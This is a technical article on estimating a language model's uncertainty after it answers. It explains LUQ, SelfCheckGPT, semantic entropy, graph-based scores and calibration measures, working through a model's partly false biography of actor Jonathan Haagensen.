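# Estimating a language model's uncertainty after it has answered: LUQ, related methods, and the comparison with doubt the model expresses itself

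## What is being estimated, and when

Uncertainty estimation gives readers a signal of how far they can trust a language model's answer. They need this signal because a model writes by picking one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another from a probability distribution, which produces fluent prose whether or not the training data contained the facts.

*LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example. Yi-34B-Chat, an open-weight chat model, was asked for a biography of Jonathan Haagensen. Its answer, about 180 words long, describes him as a Danish actor, model and singer, born in Copenhagen in 1979, who made his name in the television series *Borgen*. Haagensen is an actor, model and singer, but he is Brazilian and grew up in Rio de Janeiro. The answer contains no hedges, and its false statements read like the true ones. In two further samples, the same model described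 him as Brazilian, but gave his birth year as 1983 in one and 1974 in the other. Anyone who saw all three answers would distrust the birth date, but the first answer alone gives the reader no sign that it might be wrong.

### Uncertainty and confidence

Many papers treat *uncertainty* and *confidence* as plain opposites. Zhang and colleagues keep them apart, and the difference decides what a score can be used for. Uncertainty is the spread of a model's possible answers to a question. Confidence is the model's degree of support for one particular answer. For a question $x$ and possible answers $r$, the usual formal versions are the entropy of the answers and the probability of a single answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

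$$U(x) = -\sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\,\log p(r \mid x) \qquad\qquad C(x,r) = \prod_i p(r_i \mid r_{<i}, x)$$

Suppose a model asked for Haagensen's nationality answers "Brazilian" with probability 2/3 and "Danish" with probability 1/3. Its confidence is 0.67 in the first answer and 0.33 in the second, while its uncertainty about the question is a single figure, 0.92 bits. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, also distinguish scores for a question from scores for a question paired with an answer. A score for the question can indicate that the model is unreliable about Haagensen, but it is the same for the Danish biography and the Brazilian ones.

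A model's answers to the same question can vary for two reasons. The model may lack the knowledge, which more or better training data can help with. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty. The question may also have several good answers, which they call aleatoric uncertainty, and more data can't remove it. For example, a model asked to name a Brazilian film may well give a different title each time and be right each time. Variation is therefore a reason to distrust the answers only when it comes from missing knowledge.

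On paper the two come apart neatly. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, and imagine many versions of the model with slightly different ones. Then

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each version (aleatoric), and the second measures how much the versions disagree (epistemic). If one version assigns all its probability to Haagensen being Brazilian and another assigns all of it to his being Danish, their pooled answers split evenly, which gives one bit of uncertainty. Neither version has any uncertainty by itself, so the whole bit is epistemic and reflects missing knowledge. If the same two versions predict a coin toss, each splits evenly between heads and tails, so the total is again one bit, but all of it is aleatoric.

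Hardly anyone can run this calculation on a large language model. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that it needs a distribution over parameters that are extremely numerous and often inaccessible. Token probabilities from a single model are no substitute. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), they cannot by themselves separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and they mix variation in wording with variation in meaning. For example, "10 cents" and "$0.10" split the probability although they are the same answer.

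Researchers mostly avoid the problem by choosing suitable questions. Zhang and colleagues picked biographies because the questions are clear and have definite answers, and they left ambiguous and unanswerable questions to later work. In biographies, most of the disagreement about facts presumably comes from missing knowledge. A good result on them is weak evidence that a method will work on a question like "which films should I see?"

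### When the signal appears, and where it comes from

A post-hoc estimate is a score computed after the model has generated the text. It doesn't change the text, so the biography still gives Haagensen's birthplace as Copenhagen, with no sign of doubt, unless other software displays the score or acts on it. Expressed uncertainty is doubt that the model includes in its output as it writes, either in words ("it is unclear whether") or as a number attached to a statement. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) stress in *UNCLE* that the model produces the hedge in the same pass as the answer, with almost no extra computation, and that the reader sees it at the doubtful statement.

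Kang and colleagues distinguish four sources of information for estimating a model's uncertainty. An estimator can use the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, for instance their average logarithm. It can use the model's internal states, which are lists of numbers passed from layer to layer, often with a small classifier trained to tell true answers from false ones. It can draw several answers to the same question and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. These sampling-based or consistency methods include LUQ (Long-text Uncertainty Quantification), which Zhang and colleagues built for answers of a hundred words or more. Finally, an estimator can use the model's own statement of how sure it is.

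| Signal | When it appears | Source | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | Afterwards | Token probabilities | Probabilities |
| Classifier on internal states | Afterwards | Internal states | The model's weights |
| Disagreement among samples | Afterwards | Agreement among samples | Text only |
| Elicited confidence | Afterwards | The model's own statement | Text only |
| Hedge or number in the answer | While writing | The model's own statement | Text only |

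Elicited confidence, the number a model gives when asked how sure it is of a finished statement, is hard to classify. It is produced after the answer, like the post-hoc estimates, but the model states it itself, as it does a hedge, so papers differ on where to put it. Kang and colleagues list it among the scores for detecting false answers, next to token probabilities. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes verbal methods as prompts about a response that already exists. Yang and colleagues, however, include models that answer first and then rate themselves in their discussion of training models to express uncertainty. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) puts elicited numbers and hedging language into one "verbalization-based" family.

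Two papers on "verbalized uncertainty" may have tested quite different things, so a result from one may not hold for the other. A stated percentage doesn't show which kind was tested, since a model can write "I am 70% sure" in the middle of a paragraph as well as after its answer. It helps to check whether the model wrote the number before it finished answering.

Researchers can disagree even about the source of an estimate. In a method known as P(True), the experimenter shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and records the probability of the token "True". Kang and colleagues count this as self-checking, while Liang and colleagues group it with the token-probability methods because the estimate is a token probability, and both descriptions are accurate.

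### Comparing texts and splitting them into claims

Matching words is not enough to decide whether two samples agree, so many methods use a natural language inference (NLI) model. This is a fairly small classifier that takes two texts and returns the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For example, the first Brazilian biography entails "Haagensen is an actor" and contradicts "Haagensen is Danish". It is neutral towards "Haagensen released an album in 2014" because it doesn't mention albums.

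"Born in Copenhagen" entails "born in Denmark", but not the other way around, so researchers who want to know whether two short answers mean the same thing often require entailment in both directions. An NLI model used this way compares the texts with each other and doesn't check them against facts. If both place Haagensen in Copenhagen, it reports agreement even if that is false.

Whole biographies are an awkward unit for such comparisons, and sentences are only a little better. The opening sentence of the Danish biography gives a nationality, three occupations, a date of birth and a birthplace, some true and some false. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found the same mixture in 40% of the sentences in the biographies ChatGPT wrote for them, with an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence. They therefore split text into atomic claims (they say "atomic facts"),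 short statements that each carry one piece of information, such as "Haagensen is Danish" or "Haagensen is a singer". The answers that Zhang and colleagues collected contained between 36 and 52 atomic claims on average, depending on the model. A text's FActScore is the share of its atomic claims that a reference source, usually Wikipedia, supports. It is the most common measure of factuality for long answers.

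### The measures

Uncertainty has no ground truth. As Liang and colleagues put it, researchers must test an uncertainty score against another property that does, usually correctness. Four measures are common in these tests.

*Correlation with factuality* suits whole long answers, which are rarely simply right or wrong. For example, suppose four biographies have uncertainty scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and 90%, 60%, 70% and 20% of their claims are true, respectively. Pearson's coefficient, which measures how close the points are to a straight line, is −0.90. Spearman's, which uses only the order, is −0.80 rather than −1 because the third biography is more accurate than the second despite its higher uncertainty score. The coefficient should be negative because a higher uncertainty score should go with a smaller share of true claims. Zhang and colleagues call a coefficient strong if its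 absolute value is between 0.7 and 0.9, and moderate if it is between 0.5 and 0.7.

The other three measures need items that are either right or wrong. Here are five claims from the Danish biography, with invented confidences.

| Claim about Haagensen | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| He is an actor | 0.9 | Yes |
| He is a model | 0.8 | Yes |
| He is Danish | 0.6 | No |
| He is a singer | 0.5 | Yes |
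| He was born in Copenhagen | 0.2 | No |

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item gets a higher confidence, or equivalently a lower uncertainty score, than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Three true claims and two false ones make six true-false pairs. The true claim has the higher confidence in every pair except "singer" and "Danish", so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

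Methods often differ only modestly on this scale. Liang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had answered trivia questions correctly. The classifier scored 0.87 using information about the meanings of twenty sampled answers, and 0.91 when they added token probabilities and everything they recorded from inside the network. For short factual answers, at least, agreement among samples provided most of the information useful for predicting correctness.

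The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower is better. For the five claims, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.14. A model gets the best expected score by stating its confidence honestly. If 70% of a certain kind of claim are true, a model that always states 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21, and one that always states 1.0 can expect 0.30. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes training that uses the squared error directly to teach a model to state its confidence well.

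*Calibration error* measures how far stated confidence departs from actual frequency. In a perfectly calibrated set, 70% of the statements given 70% are true. The usual procedure sorts items into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share that are true. With one bin for confidences above 0.7 and one for the rest, the upper bin has an average of 0.85 and is entirely true, a gap of 0.15. The lower bin has an average of 0.43 and is one-third true, a gap of 0.10. Weighting the gaps by the number of claims gives 0.12. (Five claims are far too few for a real test, and the figure also depends on where one puts the boundaries.)

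If every confidence in the table is halved, the order stays the same, so the AUROC stays at 0.83. But the Brier score worsens from 0.14 to 0.27 and the calibration error from 0.12 to 0.30. An evaluation based only on ranking would score both versions the same, even though the halved version gives a confidence of only 0.45 to the plain fact that Haagensen is an actor. Conversely, a constant score equal to the overall accuracy has no calibration error but doesn't rank the claims.

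Most methods aim only to rank answers from less to more reliable. In Liang and colleagues' survey, 81 of the 146 papers that test scores against correctness report only ranking measures. Zhang and colleagues say they want lower uncertainty to go with higher factuality, not calibrated probabilities, which they consider unrealistic for long text. They have a point, because it is hard to say what "70% sure" would mean for a biography with forty claims, some true and some false. Their argument is weaker for single claims. Kang and colleagues describe how to convert raw scores into probabilities afterwards, for example by fitting a logistic regression, but the better conversions need answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

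Ranking a model's answers by uncertainty is enough for someone who wants to discard the most uncertain tenth. Someone deciding whether an answer with a score of 0.5 is safe to act on needs more than a ranking, and the decision can differ between models. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the average LUQ uncertainty was 0.21 for GPT-4 and 0.62 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, so someone using a cut-off of 0.5 would accept a typical GPT-4 answer and reject a typical Gemini 1.0 Pro answer. The researchers advise setting the threshold separately for each model and task.

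## Scoring a short answer, and why the same scores fail on long ones

Suppose someone asks a model "Where did Jonathan Haagensen grow up?" ten times, with random sampling on, and gets four different wordings, each appearing exactly as often as the model's probabilities predict. Real samples would match those probabilities only roughly.

| Answer | Times sampled | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 4 | 0.4 |
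| He grew up in Rio de Janeiro | 2 | 0.2 |
| Copenhagen | 3 | 0.3 |
| São Paulo | 1 | 0.1 |

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2025), Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues collected nearly thirty ways of scoring such answers and tested them on common tasks. The formulas below follow their versions.

### Scores from token probabilities

The cheapest score uses the sequence probability, the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Treat each word as one token, and suppose the model gives "Rio" a probability of 0.4 and is then certain of "de" and "Janeiro". The answer "Rio de Janeiro" has a probability of 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.4, so its uncertainty is

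$$U(x) = 1 - P(y \mid x) = 0.6$$

This requires only one answer, but it also requires the token probabilities, and many commercial services return only text. Users of those services can instead use the share of samples with the same wording, here four out of ten.

Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so long answers tend to look less certain than short ones. The usual correction for an answer of $L$ tokens is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

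$$\bar P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)^{1/L}$$

(Perplexity, another common score, is the reciprocal of this number.) "Rio de Janeiro" now gets 0.74. The full sentence means the same thing and the model is only half as likely to write it, but it gets 0.79. The two-word answer "São Paulo" gets 0.32, higher than "Copenhagen" at 0.30, although the model answers "Copenhagen" three times as often.

Both scores ignore the alternatives to the answer. An entropy estimate takes them in by averaging over all $K$ samples:

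$$U(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log_2 P(y^{(k)} \mid x)$$

The ten answers give 1.85 bits. Part of that total only reflects the model's choice between two ways of writing "Rio de Janeiro".

### Scores from meaning

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, removes the part due to wording. An NLI model compares the sampled answers in pairs, and answers that entail each other go into the same cluster. The score is the entropy over the $M$ clusters:

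$$U_{\mathrm{SE}}(x) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|C_m|}{K}\,\log_2 \hat P_m(x), \qquad \hat P_m(x) = \sum_{y \in C_m} P(y \mid x)$$

Here $|C_m|$ is the number of samples in cluster $m$, and the second sum counts each distinct wording once. The two Rio wordings merge, leaving clusters with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an entropy of 1.30 bits. The difference can be much larger, as with an opinion question described by Liang and colleagues, on which a small model spread its probability over many phrasings that all took the same side. If token probabilities are unavailable, one can replace $\hat P_m$ with the share of samples in the cluster, which gives the same result here.

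An even simpler score is the number of semantic sets, which is the number of clusters, here three. An 8–1–1 split would also score three, although its semantic entropy is only 0.92 bits. Counting clusters also assumes that if answer A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, but an NLI model's judgements may not be that consistent.

In 2023, Lin, Trivedi and Sun proposed measures that treat each answer as a node in a graph and link every pair with a similarity $S_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. These measures don't require sorting the answers into clusters. The similarity can be the NLI model's entailment probability, one minus its contradiction probability, or the share of words the two answers have in common. In the example, it is 1 if two answers name the same city and 0 otherwise.

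The *degree* of an answer, $D_{ii}$, is the sum of its similarities to all ten answers, itself included. Each Rio answer has a degree of 6, each Copenhagen answer 3 and the São Paulo answer 1. The uncertainty is

$$U_{\mathrm{Deg}}(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i} D_{ii} = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 6 + 3 \cdot 3 + 1 \cdot 1}{100} = 0.54$$

This is the chance that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, name different cities. Unlike a count of clusters, the degrees also give a confidence for each answer, which is its degree divided by ten (0.3 for "Copenhagen", for example).

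The *eigenvalue* score turns the count of clusters into a continuous quantity. It uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\mathrm{EigV}}(x) = \sum_{k} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

When similarities are all-or-nothing, the score equals the number of clusters, so it is 3 here. With partial similarities, it can fall between whole numbers. For two answers with similarity $s$, it is $2/(1+s)$, which gives 2 if they have nothing in common, 1.33 if they are half alike and 1 if they match.

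*Eccentricity* places similar answers close together, using the Laplacian's eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates, and measures how far the answers lie from their centre. In the example, each Rio answer is 0.26 from the centre, each Copenhagen answer 0.48 and the São Paulo answer 0.95. The score is the square root of the sum of the squared distances, which is 1.41.

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct, and subtracting it from one gives an uncertainty score. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.7 for "Rio de Janeiro", the uncertainty is 0.3. Someone without access to probabilities can ask the model several times and use the share of "True" replies instead.

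| Score | Value in the example | Applies to | Answers needed | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − sequence probability | 0.60 | "Rio de Janeiro" | 1 | Token probabilities |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.74 (higher is surer) | "Rio de Janeiro" | 1 | Token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy | 1.30 bits | The question | 10 | Token probabilities, or text if one counts samples |
| Number of semantic sets | 3 | The question | 10 | Text |
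| Eigenvalue | 3 | The question | 10 | Text |
| Degree | 0.54 | The question, or each answer | 10 | Text |
| Eccentricity | 1.41 | The question, or each answer | 10 | Text |
| 1 − P(True) | 0.30 | "Rio de Janeiro" | 1 and a check | Token probabilities, or text with repeated checks |

### Which scores work on which tasks

Vashurin and colleagues ran most of their tests on two open models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, and measured the results with the prediction rejection ratio. To compute it, one discards the most uncertain answers first and tracks the average quality of the rest. The ratio is 0 if discarding by uncertainty works no better than discarding at random, and 1 if it works as well as discarding the worst answers first.

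No score was best on every task. The degree score generally did well on trivia questions and questions about a conversation, but on multiple-choice questions the sampling-based scores did much worse than the sequence probability. A model choosing from a few options can't vary its answer much, so ten samples add little to the probability it already gave. The researchers recommend probability-based scores for short answers because they often match the sampling-based ones with a fraction of the computation. They also criticize many papers for leaving the plain sequence probability out of their comparisons, which makes newer methods look better than they are.

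P(True) was mostly no better than chance in these tests. The researchers suspect that their models were too small to judge their own answers, because earlier work had found that P(True) beat sequence probability in models with 70 billion parameters or more. But size can't be the whole explanation. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming problems. On trivia, P(True) reached an AUROC of 0.86 with Qwen3-4B, the best of the 16 scores tested on that model's direct answers, but only 0.49 with the similarly small Llama-3.2-3B. It is therefore worth testing P(True) on a particular model before using it.

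The degree and eigenvalue scores ranked highest in that comparison, averaged over four small models and seven measures. The degree score had mixed results on DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model tested only on direct answers. The score's AUROC on mathematics was 0.68, slightly higher than for any small model's direct answers. On trivia it was only 0.57, against 0.70 to 0.84 for the small models, and on programming it was 0.41, which is worse than chance. The overall ranking excludes DeepSeek-V3, so it is poor evidence about large models.

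Eccentricity had an AUROC of 0.26 on trivia with Llama-3.2-1B, where the degree score had 0.81. This looks like an artefact. Reversing the eccentricity score would give 0.74, so it does carry information, and Vashurin and colleagues found it among the best scores for chat models. The low AUROC is therefore more likely due to a difference in how the two groups computed or oriented the score than to a real failure on short answers.

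### What happens as answers get longer

Vashurin and colleagues also sorted their results by output length. These are the rejection ratios for some of the scores, using NLI entailment as the similarity for the graph measures.

| Score | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
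| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Number of semantic sets | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Degree | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Eccentricity | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The probability scores lose most of their usefulness as outputs get longer, while the degree and eccentricity scores still work well. But the type of task also changes with length. The shortest outputs are mostly multiple-choice answers, and many of the longest are probably worked solutions to mathematics problems, which still lead to a single result. Even a thousand-character output is only about 170 words long.

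The same table in their paper shows that the degree score worked less well on longer texts when the researchers defined similarity as the absence of contradiction. Its ratio dropped from 0.58 for outputs of 86–138 characters to 0.20 for the longest group. The NLI model's contradiction probabilities had become a poor guide to quality, yet they are what one would want to use to compare two biographies with conflicting dates.

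Ou and colleagues saw a similar change when they had models reason step by step before answering, which turns a short answer into a long text. With Qwen3-4B on trivia, sequence probability's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65, while the degree score's rose from 0.76 to 0.88. In the overall ranking, sequence probability dropped ten places and semantic entropy rose six. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B got about 83% right when it reasoned first, yet sequence probability had a calibration error of 0.82. Such a large error would be expected if almost every solution, right or wrong, had a probability close to zero.

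### Why whole biographies defeat these scores

If a 200-word biography has 250 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its sequence probability is about four in a trillion. Subtracting that from 1 leaves almost exactly 1, so nearly every biography gets the same score.

Length normalisation brings the number back to 0.9 but hides the errors. If the model is unsure of the birth year and gives that one token a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.9, the normalised probability of the whole biography falls from 0.900 to 0.895. Whether the model mentions a film or an album first could easily change the score more, even though the order has nothing to do with whether the biography is true.

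Token probabilities also depend on everything the model has already written. Vashurin and colleagues point out that an early false claim can lead to more. A model that has just called Haagensen Danish may give "Copenhagen" a high probability as his birthplace, even if it would rarely name Copenhagen when asked directly.

Comparing meanings has a different problem, which is that two biographies almost never entail each other, because each contains details the other lacks. If answers had to entail each other to share a cluster, ten samples would form ten clusters, and the counting version of semantic entropy would be 3.32 bits whether or not the biographies conflict. Vashurin and colleagues use a looser rule for counting semantic sets, which merges two answers if entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions, however probable "neutral" is. A pair that the NLI model rates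 as 90% neutral, 7% entailment and 3% contradiction in both directions would count as having the same meaning.

In practice the comparison tends to overstate agreement. Zhang and colleagues report that the older methods find unexpectedly high similarity between all pairs of long answers, which keeps the graph scores within a narrow range. If every pair among ten biographies has a similarity of 0.95, the degree score is 0.045 and the eigenvalue score is 1.05. If the similarity is 0.90, the scores are 0.09 and 1.10. These differences could still rank biographies correctly if the similarities were exact, but small errors by the NLI model are enough to obscure them.

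Zhang and colleagues, who built LUQ to avoid this problem, tested the older scores on biographies written by six models from 2023 and early 2024. The table gives the scores' Pearson correlations with factuality for four of those models. A useful uncertainty score should have a strong negative correlation.

| Score | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Yi-34B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | – | – | – | −0.21 |
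| Semantic entropy | – | – | – | −0.56 |
| Number of semantic sets | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.53 | −0.26 |
| Eigenvalue | −0.37 | −0.30 | −0.73 | −0.49 |
| Degree | −0.04 | −0.22 | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| Eccentricity | −0.25 | −0.11 | −0.50 | −0.28 |
| Word overlap | −0.45 | −0.68 | −0.67 | −0.70 |

(The first two rows are mostly empty because the researchers had no access to the internals of the three closed models.)

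The figures for GPT-4 are low partly because it declined to answer about 13% of the questions and was mostly accurate on the rest. Its biographies therefore differed little in factuality, which left less variation for any score to detect. The GPT-3.5 column is better evidence against the graph measures. On the same biographies, eccentricity reached only −0.11, while plain word overlap between samples, which uses no NLI model, reached −0.68.

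Word overlap is a crude measure. "He grew up in Rio" and "He grew up in Copenhagen" share most of their words, while "Rio de Janeiro" contains fewer than half the words of the full sentence that means the same thing. Word overlap probably does better on long texts because every changed name, date or film title lowers it a little, so the differences add up over 200 words, whereas a single overall judgement can miss them. It still isn't dependable. For GPT-3.5, its correlation weakens to −0.52 when only the rankings are compared, and to −0.42 on a second set of questions, about diseases.

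The older scores do not fail with every model. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, the eigenvalue score reached −0.73 and did better than word overlap. Someone who tested only that model might have concluded that whole-text comparison works well enough.

Even a score that ranked biographies perfectly would give a reader only one number for about forty claims. High uncertainty doesn't show whether the birthplace or the list of films is doubtful, and discarding the whole text discards its true claims too. Vashurin and colleagues therefore scored each claim in a biography separately, using only that claim's tokens. On 2,499 claims that Mistral 7B made about famous people, the sequence probability of a claim's tokens had an AUROC of 0.65, and P(True), asked about each claim separately, had an AUROC of 0.62.

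The best method in that test, claim-conditioned probability, reached 0.74. It takes the model's alternative tokens at each position and uses an NLI model to check whether substituting each one would preserve the claim's meaning or contradict it. It ignores tokens that do neither. Probability split between "1979" and "1983" therefore counts as uncertainty, but a split between "actor" and "performer" doesn't. Vashurin and colleagues left sampling-based scores out of this test, arguing that other samples may differ too much and never mention the claim.

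## How LUQ scores a long answer

LUQ takes each sentence of a biography separately and measures how far the model's other biographies of the same person support it. As with short answers, the assumption is that a model will tend to repeat a fact it has learned but will give a different answer each time if it is guessing.

### From sentences to one score

Zhang and colleagues start with the model's original answer and ask the same question $n$ more times, with random sampling on, so that they have $n+1$ answers. They split each answer into sentences. An NLI model then compares each sentence $s$ with each of the other answers $r'$, taking the other answer as given and judging whether the sentence follows from it. It produces a raw score, called a logit, for each of its three classes. LUQ uses only the logits for entailment, $l_e$, and contradiction, $l_c$:

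$$P(\text{entail} \mid s, r') = \frac{e^{l_e}}{e^{l_e} + e^{l_c}}$$

This is the support that $r'$ gives to the sentence. The rest is averaging. If answer $r_i$ has $M$ sentences, its similarity to $r'$ is their average support, and the model's confidence in $r_i$ is its average similarity to the other $n$ answers:

$$S(r_i, r') = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(\text{entail} \mid s_j, r') \qquad\qquad C(x, r_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r' \neq r_i} S(r_i, r')$$

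The uncertainty about the question is one minus the average confidence in all $n+1$ answers:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i} \big(1 - C(x, r_i)\big)$$

Suppose a shortened version of the Danish biography of Haagensen has four sentences, and the model has written two other biographies. The support figures are invented.

| Sentence | Support from sample 1 | Support from sample 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
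| Haagensen is an actor and model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| He began his career as a model | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| He has appeared in several series and films | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| He was born in Copenhagen in 1979 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The confidence in this answer is 0.68. If the other two answers have confidences of 0.70 and 0.66, the average is 0.68 and the uncertainty is 0.32.

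The fourth sentence's average support of only 0.15 is a clear warning, but it is hard to see in the final score. The problem gets worse as answers get longer. In a biography with nine sentences supported at 0.90 and one at 0.15, the confidence is 0.83. If the other answers have similar confidences, the uncertainty is about 0.17, lower than GPT-4's average of 0.21 in the researchers' tests.

One of their own examples shows this. Yi-34B-Chat wrote three biographies of the actor Chadwick Boseman, which the researchers present as a case of low uncertainty because most of the sentences agree. But the first biography says he was born in November 1976, and the other two say November 1977. All three say he died in August 2020 aged 43, which fits only the first date. Someone who saw only the LUQ score would have no reason to check the year.

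### SelfCheckGPT and what LUQ changed

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) introduced the idea of checking each sentence against other samples in *SelfCheckGPT*. They tried five ways to make the comparison, including word frequencies, automatically generated quiz questions, and asking a language model whether a sample supports the sentence. The version closest to LUQ uses an NLI model and scores a sentence by its average probability of contradiction, computed from the same two logits.

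The entailment and contradiction probabilities add up to one, so averaging the contradiction probabilities over a biography gives one minus LUQ's confidence in it. The choice between the two therefore makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues say they chose entailment because an answer can be irrelevant without contradicting anything, which would matter if the formula included the neutral class.

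SelfCheckGPT scores only the original answer, while LUQ scores every answer and takes the average. In the example above, both give 0.32. The results differ when the original answer is unusual. If its confidence is 0.40 and the other two answers have 0.75 each, SelfCheckGPT gives 0.60 and LUQ gives 0.37. SelfCheckGPT seems more useful to a reader who has to judge the unusual answer, because it measures confidence in that answer, while LUQ measures uncertainty about the question.

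In tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, LUQ had a stronger Pearson correlation than SelfCheckGPT with the factuality of the original answer alone, for all six models. This is probably because NLI judgements are noisy, and scoring several answers evens out some of the noise. But the advantage was small, and SelfCheckGPT had the stronger rank correlation for two models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Tulu-2-70B.

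Manakul and colleagues had tested their scores on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The NLI version's passage scores correlated at 0.74 with the human judgements, compared with 0.57 for the average token probability. Asking a language model about each sentence gave the highest correlation, 0.78, but needed more computation.

Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article raised the NLI version's correlation only from 0.74 to 0.79, so for these passages the model's own samples were almost as useful to the NLI classifier as a short trustworthy text. The language-model version's correlation rose more, from 0.78 to 0.86.

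### The missing "neutral" class

LUQ's formula has no place for the neutral logit. These are three possible results for a sentence:

| Logits: entailment, contradiction, neutral | Full entailment probability | LUQ's support |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −5 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| −3, −4, 5 | 0.0003 | 0.73 |
| −4, −3, 5 | 0.0001 | 0.27 |

In the second row, the NLI model assigns almost all the probability to "neutral", meaning that the other answer neither supports nor contradicts the sentence. The support score is still the same as in the first row, because it depends only on the difference between the entailment and contradiction logits. The third row swaps those two logits, which lowers the support to 0.27 even though the NLI model still classifies the pair as "neutral".

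SelfCheckGPT treats neutrality in the same way. According to the model card for its classifier, Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3 (large) fine-tuned to Multi-NLI (MNLI)*, the developers trained it on all three classes and then removed the neutral output. In the card's example, the known text says that the footballer Kyle Walker will remain Manchester City captain after reports about his private life. The classifier gives the sentence "Kyle Walker has a personal issue" a 0.71 probability of entailment and 0.29 of contradiction. Many people would say that the text suggests this without establishing it, but the classifier can no longer label the sentence neutral.

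Zhang and colleagues drop the neutral class because, they say, neutral sentences generally don't affect an answer's factuality. That is true of a remark like "he continues to inspire many", but the Danish biography's statement that Haagensen released his first album in 2014 is a checkable claim, even though the other two biographies neither support nor contradict it.

Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *AGSC* that 40% to 70% of the sentences in their tests were neutral. Their own method sets aside a neutral sentence if its entailment and contradiction probabilities are nearly equal. If the probabilities differ by more than 0.1, it splits the sentence into atomic claims and scores those instead.

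Restoring the neutral class also has a drawback, because a sentence that the other answers don't mention would get almost no support, even if it is true and the model just gave different details each time. Whether restoring it is better depends on how much one wants to penalise facts that appear in only one answer.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, found that the full entailment probability beat LUQ's ratio in all ten of their tests on single claims. But when they scored biographies by averaging over sentences, the ratio correlated more strongly with factuality for three of five models. So the small difference between two very low probabilities seems to carry some information, at least when averaged over many sentences.

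### LUQ-Pair and LUQ-Atomic

Zhang and colleagues offer two variants. *LUQ-Pair* deals with the length of the texts. NLI models can struggle when one text is 200 words long, so LUQ-Pair compares a sentence with each sentence of the other answer in turn and keeps the highest support:

$$P(\text{entail} \mid s, r') = \max_{s' \in r'} P(\text{entail} \mid s, s')$$

Taking the highest value makes sense if unrelated sentences score low, but they may not when the neutral class is missing. Suppose LUQ-Pair compares "He was born in Copenhagen in 1979" with a biography that says he was born in Rio in 1983. The sentence about Rio contradicts it and gives a support score of perhaps 0.02. A later sentence saying that he still works in entertainment is unrelated, but could give 0.73, as in the table above. LUQ-Pair would keep the 0.73, so the contradiction would not affect the score.

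*LUQ-Atomic* deals with sentences that mix true and false statements. It uses ChatGPT to split each answer into atomic claims, then scores each claim the way LUQ scores a sentence. "Danish actor, model and singer" becomes several claims, so a sample can support "actor" and contradict "Danish". The final score is still an average over the whole answer.

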